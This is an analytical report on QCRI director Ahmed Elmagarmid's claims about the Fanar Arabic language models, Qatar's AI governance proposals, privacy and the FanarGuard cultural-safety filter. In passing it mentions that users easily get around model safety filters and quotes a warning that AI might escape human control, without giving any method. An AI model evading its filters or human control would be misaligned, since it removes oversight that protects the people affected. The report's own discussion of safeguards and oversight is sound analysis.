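The clearest evidence for Elmagarmid's claim about cultural sensitivity is a test of how well answers fit Arab norms, on which Fanar scored 4.3 and the three global models scored between 3.3 and 3.5. However, QCRI designed that test and used a custom cultural test to guide Fanar's training, so the comparison favours Fanar. Llama and Qwen3 both scored higher than Fanar on the PalmX culture test.

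None of these comparisons includes ChatGPT or Gemini, the two products he named. QCRI did compare Fanar with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, in writing poetry. Two Arabic linguists rated the models' attempts to complete 50 classical poems on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4o scored higher than QCRI's dedicated poetry model on poetic quality (5.7 to 4.8), meaning and coherence, and lower only on fluency. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that global developers ignore Arabic.

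Competition has increased since. In September 2026 the Saudi company Humain announced humain-m3, an Arabic model it had commissioned from the AI developer MiniMax (TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026)). In October a university and a company in Abu Dhabi released Jais 3, which *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) describes as a tool for mastering Arabic dialects. Google says the Middle East and North Africa is among the world's leading regions in adopting Gemini (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026), but this is the company's claim about its own product, and people in the region may be using it in English or French.

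Training text remained scarce even after the work began to draw more attention. In August 2026, Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* still listed the lack of Arabic data among the main obstacles to Qatar's plans. Collecting this data is also the part of the work QCRI is best placed to do, with contributions from the national library, Al Jazeera and Qatar University.

Elmagarmid's decision not to chase ChatGPT was sensible given QCRI's means. But even if the institute is "not competing" in what it tries to build, someone in Doha with a question in Arabic can put it to Fanar, Gemini or Jais, and will probably use whichever answers best. By December 2025 Elmagarmid had a different answer to this problem. He acknowledged to Qatar News Agency that many global models "may be more powerful", but said privacy was what most distinguished Fanar.

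### Qatar as a hub for AI companies

Elmagarmid's economic remarks in this period are brief. At the 2025 summit, he cited the announcement of the company Qai and the firms present as signs that Qatar "is becoming a hub for artificial intelligence companies and ideas". This is more optimistic than the 2021 article, in which he and his co-authors expected Qatar to remain a net importer of AI.

Companies attend trade events to find customers as well as to set up offices, so their presence is weak evidence of a hub. Numbers of new firms, jobs or exports would be better evidence, but he gave none. Qai has since become active, and Gulf Times describes it as a global technology company headquartered in Qatar. Qatar Foundation has also signed a memorandum with Scale AI as a step towards a regional centre. Both developments fit his prediction, but the second relies on foreign expertise, as does Fanar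 2.0. Many AI companies could do business in Qatar while the country still imports most of its technology.

He also said at the 2024 launch that many companies used QCRI's language technology and that the institute had "done a lot of technology transfer". He did not name the companies or say how much their use of it was worth. Abbas and colleagues later reported that the websites IslamWeb and IslamOnline had integrated Fanar's system for religious questions, which had processed millions of queries. This shows demand for specialised Arabic AI, but it doesn't measure income for Qatar.

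### The promise of Fanar 3.0

At the launch of Fanar 2.0, Elmagarmid said that QCRI had already begun work on Fanar 3.0, "which will be released in December 2026". In early November, QCRI's *Fanar GenAI Platform* page listed technical papers for the first two versions only. No English-language report of the release had appeared by 5 December 2026, though Fanar 3.0 could still come out that month.

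Abbas and colleagues wrote that for Fanar 3.0 they would explore training a "mixture of experts" model from scratch. This kind of model has many specialised parts but uses only a few for each token, so it needs less computation to run than its size would suggest. Training from scratch would free QCRI from Google's design choices and let it use its own tokenizer again. The team had ruled this out for version 2.0 because training a 27-billion-parameter model from scratch would have far exceeded its computing budget. It also wants a much larger collection of high-quality Arabic text, which it says will take sustained investment.

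Elmagarmid has apparently said little publicly about Fanar in 2026. His comment about expanding its impact across the Arab world may be the most recent, since HBKU lists a release about the enhanced platform under 12 February 2026, two months after the launch.

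## What has he said about responsible use, regulation and international cooperation?

Elmagarmid has supported voluntary rules for most uses of AI in Qatar, followed by binding law once there is evidence of what works. He has also called for human control over critical infrastructure, ethical principles that fit Qatari norms, and international agreements on data and AI. These proposals come from two texts he co-wrote, published in 2021 and 2023. His individual remarks are much less specific and mostly concern Fanar, which he presents as private and respectful of local culture.

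### Bias, opacity and local norms

*An AI-Enabled Future for Qatar and the Region*, the 2021 article, has one paragraph on ethics. In it, Elmagarmid and his four co-authors wrote that AI models outperform people on many tests, but that how the models reach decisions often remains opaque. Models can also pick up social biases from data and amplify them. The article's example is American software for setting prison sentences, which amplified racial bias even though it had no information about race. This can happen because other details, such as a person's address, often correlate with race, so the software can learn the same pattern from them.

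Their other example was social media, where platforms program their recommendation systems to keep people on the site. The co-authors said this often leads to "extreme polarization" but cited no study, and researchers disagree about how strong the effect is. If the co-authors are right, better data won't solve the problem, because the cause is the goal the company chose.

The co-authors concluded that AI recommendations in fields such as education, health and law should be ethical and "consistent with local ethical norms and practices". This is a reasonable demand of imported software, but it doesn't address cases where a local norm is unfair to some group.

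### A coalition of small nations on data

In the same article, Elmagarmid and his co-authors worried that governments were restricting the flow of data across borders to protect privacy and security. They proposed that Qatar form a coalition of small nations to give them "an effective voice in global forums on data exchange".

They cited Data Free Flow with Trust, an initiative from the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, as an effort to write suitable rules. Under this initiative, governments should let useful data cross borders, provided they have safeguards for privacy and security. To show what sharing data can achieve, the co-authors described the World Health Organization's trials of COVID-19 treatments, which combined data on over 12,000 patients from 500 hospitals in 30 countries and were too large for a small country to run alone.

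The diplomatic precedent they cited is less convincing. Qatar hosted the start of the World Trade Organization's Doha Round in 2001, but the members never completed those negotiations. They also didn't name possible members of the coalition or the data they would share. The coalition would be most useful where its members hold unusual data, such as genetic records from the Gulf, but such records are also among the most sensitive.

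### Voluntary rules first

Elmagarmid's most detailed text on regulation is a white paper he wrote with three current or former QCRI staff, *A Governance Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Qatar* (Chauhan, Chawla and colleagues, 2023). It compares rules in the European Union, the United States and Singapore, and recommends an approach for Qatar. The English edition lists Elmagarmid last and the Arabic edition lists him first, so the order of names doesn't show who wrote what. Many endnotes have access dates in July 2021, which suggests that the team wrote much of the paper before ChatGPT was released and added the passages on generative AI later.

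Some of their reasons for regulating AI are specific to Qatar. Medical systems trained mainly on data from patients of European ancestry could miss diagnoses there. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, showed a strong bias against Muslims. Newer models have filters against such output, but users can easily get around them.

The EU's AI Act, still a draft when they wrote, sorts applications by risk. It bans those with unacceptable risks and sets strict requirements, such as human oversight, for high-risk ones. For most others, it mainly requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with AI. Singapore instead started with detailed voluntary guidelines for companies, an approach called soft law.

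Chauhan and colleagues wanted Qatar to adopt the EU's risk categories but make compliance voluntary at first. Companies would learn what future laws might require, and the government could drop rules that proved unworkable. It could also try bolder ideas, such as audits of AI systems and a new intellectual property right for trained models, in Qatar's free zones, which have their own jurisdiction.

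This combination drops the binding law behind the EU's categories, so a company can ignore the rules even for a use in the "unacceptable" category. The co-authors didn't list uses that Qatar should ban, or say how much evidence would justify binding law. Their lenient approach makes more sense given their second aim of attracting AI companies.

That aim also led the co-authors to propose making Qatar a "living lab" for AI, because people from almost every country live there. The lab would have diverse datasets and fast approval for experiments on human subjects. This raises ethical problems, because foreign residents, who depend on a job to stay, may find it hard to refuse an employer's request to take part, and the proposal does not mention consent.

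They were much stricter about critical infrastructure. They called for an "AI-free moat" around systems such as the electricity and water grids, so that AI could act on them only through a human expert. They argued that conventional engineering rests on the laws of physics, whereas nobody can prove that a system that learns from data will perform safely in the real world. The principle is sound, but an expert who has approved hundreds of correct recommendations may stop checking them carefully. Some faults in a power grid also spread faster than a person can react.

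Chauhan and colleagues also wanted international accords to enforce AI laws across borders. Otherwise, they wrote, a country could do little about a small foreign company that used AI to manipulate people. They thought Qatar should help lead the negotiations. Qatar's communications minister later announced a softer initiative, HBKU's Global Alliance for AI Ethics, at a United Nations meeting in 2026. Qatar News Agency's *GAAIE a Qatari Initiative to Promote Global Digital Governance* describes the alliance's purpose in terms of cooperation and shared principles, not enforcement.

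At home, Qatar has relied mainly on strategies and guidelines, as its Gulf neighbours have. The National Cyber Security Agency published its *Guidelines for Secure Adoption of AI* in February 2024, according to Oxford Business Group's *Innovation catalyst*. This approach resembles the white paper's soft-law stage, but there is no evidence that Elmagarmid helped write the guidelines.

### Loss of control and general AI

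In the white paper's summary, Elmagarmid and his co-authors warned that AI "might escape human comprehension and control" unless safety is part of its design. This is apparently the only time he has put his name to a concern about losing control of AI. The warning has little effect on the rest of the paper. They proposed a national test system on which researchers could check the safety of models, protect them from tampering and develop watermarks for AI-generated content, but they did not suggest licensing the most powerful models or limiting their development.

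Elmagarmid may have said more in his public conversation with Michael Wooldridge about how close developers are to building artificial general intelligence and whether people would recognise it. HBKU's report on the talk, dated 6 July 2025, quotes two university officials but not Elmagarmid. One of them, acting provost Ala Al-Fuqaha, called AI that performs as wide a range of tasks as people "not a far-fetched prospect". The report refers readers to a recording on QCRI's YouTube channel.

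Wooldridge sits on QCRI's scientific advisory committee. According to Johnathan Bi's *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*, he thinks discussion of existential risk has crowded out more pressing conversations about AI. The white paper's warning suggests that Elmagarmid may disagree.

Elmagarmid's latest remarks on safety concern whether AI systems work dependably, not whether people misuse them or what the law should require. In February 2026 QCRI and Boeing held a symposium in Doha on safe and sustainable AI. In a statement that both HBKU and Boeing (2026) published, he said that "performance alone is no longer the measure of progress" and that the partners' work on automation had "a strong focus on safety and reliability". Their projects include detecting small objects early to make aircraft landings safer. In HBKU's release on Fanar 2.0, he spoke of "advancing ethical AI adoption"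 without explaining what that involves.

### Privacy and closed deployment

Elmagarmid made a more concrete argument about data protection in a December 2025 interview. Qatar News Agency's *New Fanar Platform Aims to Develop Sovereign AI Models* paraphrases the whole interview, so the wording may not be his. He described Fanar as a sovereign model, meaning one that Qatar builds and runs under national control. He conceded that many global models may be more powerful, but said they don't provide a closed environment that keeps a user's data from spreading further.

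When someone uses an ordinary chatbot, their question goes to the provider's computers, and the provider's terms determine whether it may store the text or train on it. In a closed deployment, an organisation installs the model on servers it controls, so questions and answers stay within its own network. A hospital could, for example, use the model to summarise patient records without sending them to another company.

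This is a real advantage, but an organisation can do the same with any model whose parameters are available to download, such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma (the basis of Fanar 2.0). Fanar adds further training in Arabic and a local team that can support the model.

Privacy also depends on whether a customer uses Fanar through the cloud or on its own premises, both of which HBKU offers. Elmagarmid's reported claim that organisations can use AI without exposing sensitive data to risk is too strong even for the on-premises version, because hackers and careless employees can still leak the data. Fanar 2.0 can also use other programs, so an organisation would have to stop it from passing information to outside services.

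Closed deployment doesn't make the answers more accurate, either. A false statement about a drug is just as dangerous when the model runs on a hospital's own server. Misuse may even be harder to detect, because QCRI can't see what people ask a model that runs inside another organisation.

### FanarGuard

In the same interview, Elmagarmid said that Fanar respects cultural norms and social values, which keeps its answers in line with local traditions. QCRI has built a technical safeguard for this purpose called FanarGuard, which Abbas and colleagues describe as part of the platform. Elmagarmid is not an author of the separate paper on FanarGuard's design.

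*FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes a filter that examines a question together with a model's answer. It scores the answer from 1 to 5 on harmlessness and, separately, on fit with Arab cultural norms. The operator decides how low a score must be for the system to block the answer. For example, an answer that calls frog meat a safe delicacy would pass an ordinary safety check but conflict with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies.

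The team found its first topics in logs from Fanar's public chat service, where users had flagged answers that didn't fit Arab norms. The researchers expanded them into a list that includes divorce, inheritance, abortion, apostasy and homosexuality. Language models then generated about 22,000 questions and answered them under instructions to reflect either Arab and Middle Eastern values or Western liberal ones. A panel of models from Alibaba, Google and Cohere graded the answers, and the team trained FanarGuard to predict the grades. The training set also included many examples from publicly available safety datasets.

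To test the filter, Fatehkia and colleagues had three people rate 1,448 answers to culturally sensitive questions. The version with 4 billion parameters differed from the raters' average score by an average of 0.79 points, while each rater differed from the average of the other two by 0.80. On a measure of consistency, where 1 is perfect agreement, the filter scored 0.54 and the raters 0.64. The team's claim that FanarGuard agrees with the raters better than the raters agree with each other therefore holds for average error but not for consistency.

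FanarGuard also did well on general safety tests, especially in Arabic. The team measured this with the F1 score, which rises as a filter catches more harmful answers and falls as it raises more false alarms, up to a maximum of 1. FanarGuard scored 0.83 in English and 0.82 in Arabic. WildGuard, the best filter in English, scored 0.86 there but only 0.57 in Arabic. A version of the multilingual filter PolyGuard scored slightly higher than FanarGuard in Arabic, at 0.83.

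The cultural and safety scores partly overlap, because the team told the panel to consider Arab culture and Islamic values when grading harmlessness too. An operator who ignores the cultural score but uses the safety score will therefore still apply some cultural judgements.

### Who decides which norms count?

Users' complaints influenced which topics FanarGuard covered, but QCRI's researchers wrote the grading rules and language models developed abroad applied them. Two of the three human raters were in Egypt and the third was in Sudan. The team deliberately left out differences among Arab societies and focused on how those societies differ from the West.

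There is a good case for a filter of this kind. Developers of global models also make choices about values, and much of the text they train on reflects Western views. In the team's test, 30–37% of answers from general-purpose models scored below 3 for cultural fit, compared with about 20% of answers from the first Fanar and the Saudi model ALLaM. Most of the questions came from users' complaints, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use. A school or religious website could reasonably want to block answers that fit poorly.

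But people in Arab countries disagree about many of these topics. Under the grading rules, an answer gets the lowest score if it supports views that conflict with core cultural or religious values, and the norms to respect include gender roles. The filter could therefore block a useful reply to a woman who asks for arguments against male guardianship laws. Factual answers may be affected too. The cases on which the raters disagreed most included direct factual questions on sensitive subjects, such as LGBTQ regulations in Western countries. The researchers thought some raters might have been uncomfortable judging these questions.

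This filtering is easier to defend when an organisation chooses it for a particular service and tells users about it than when a national platform applies it to everyone. Qatar's communications ministry sponsors Fanar, and one of its directors, Eman Al Kuwari, has named "cultural preservation" among the values behind the country's sovereign AI, according to the Government Communications Office's *HH Sheikha Moza bint Nasser delivers opening remarks* (2026). The white paper recommends that the government engage with industry and public interest groups on AI guidelines, which could include cultural ones. Elmagarmid has apparently not said publicly who should choose the norms for Fanar, or how users could object to them.
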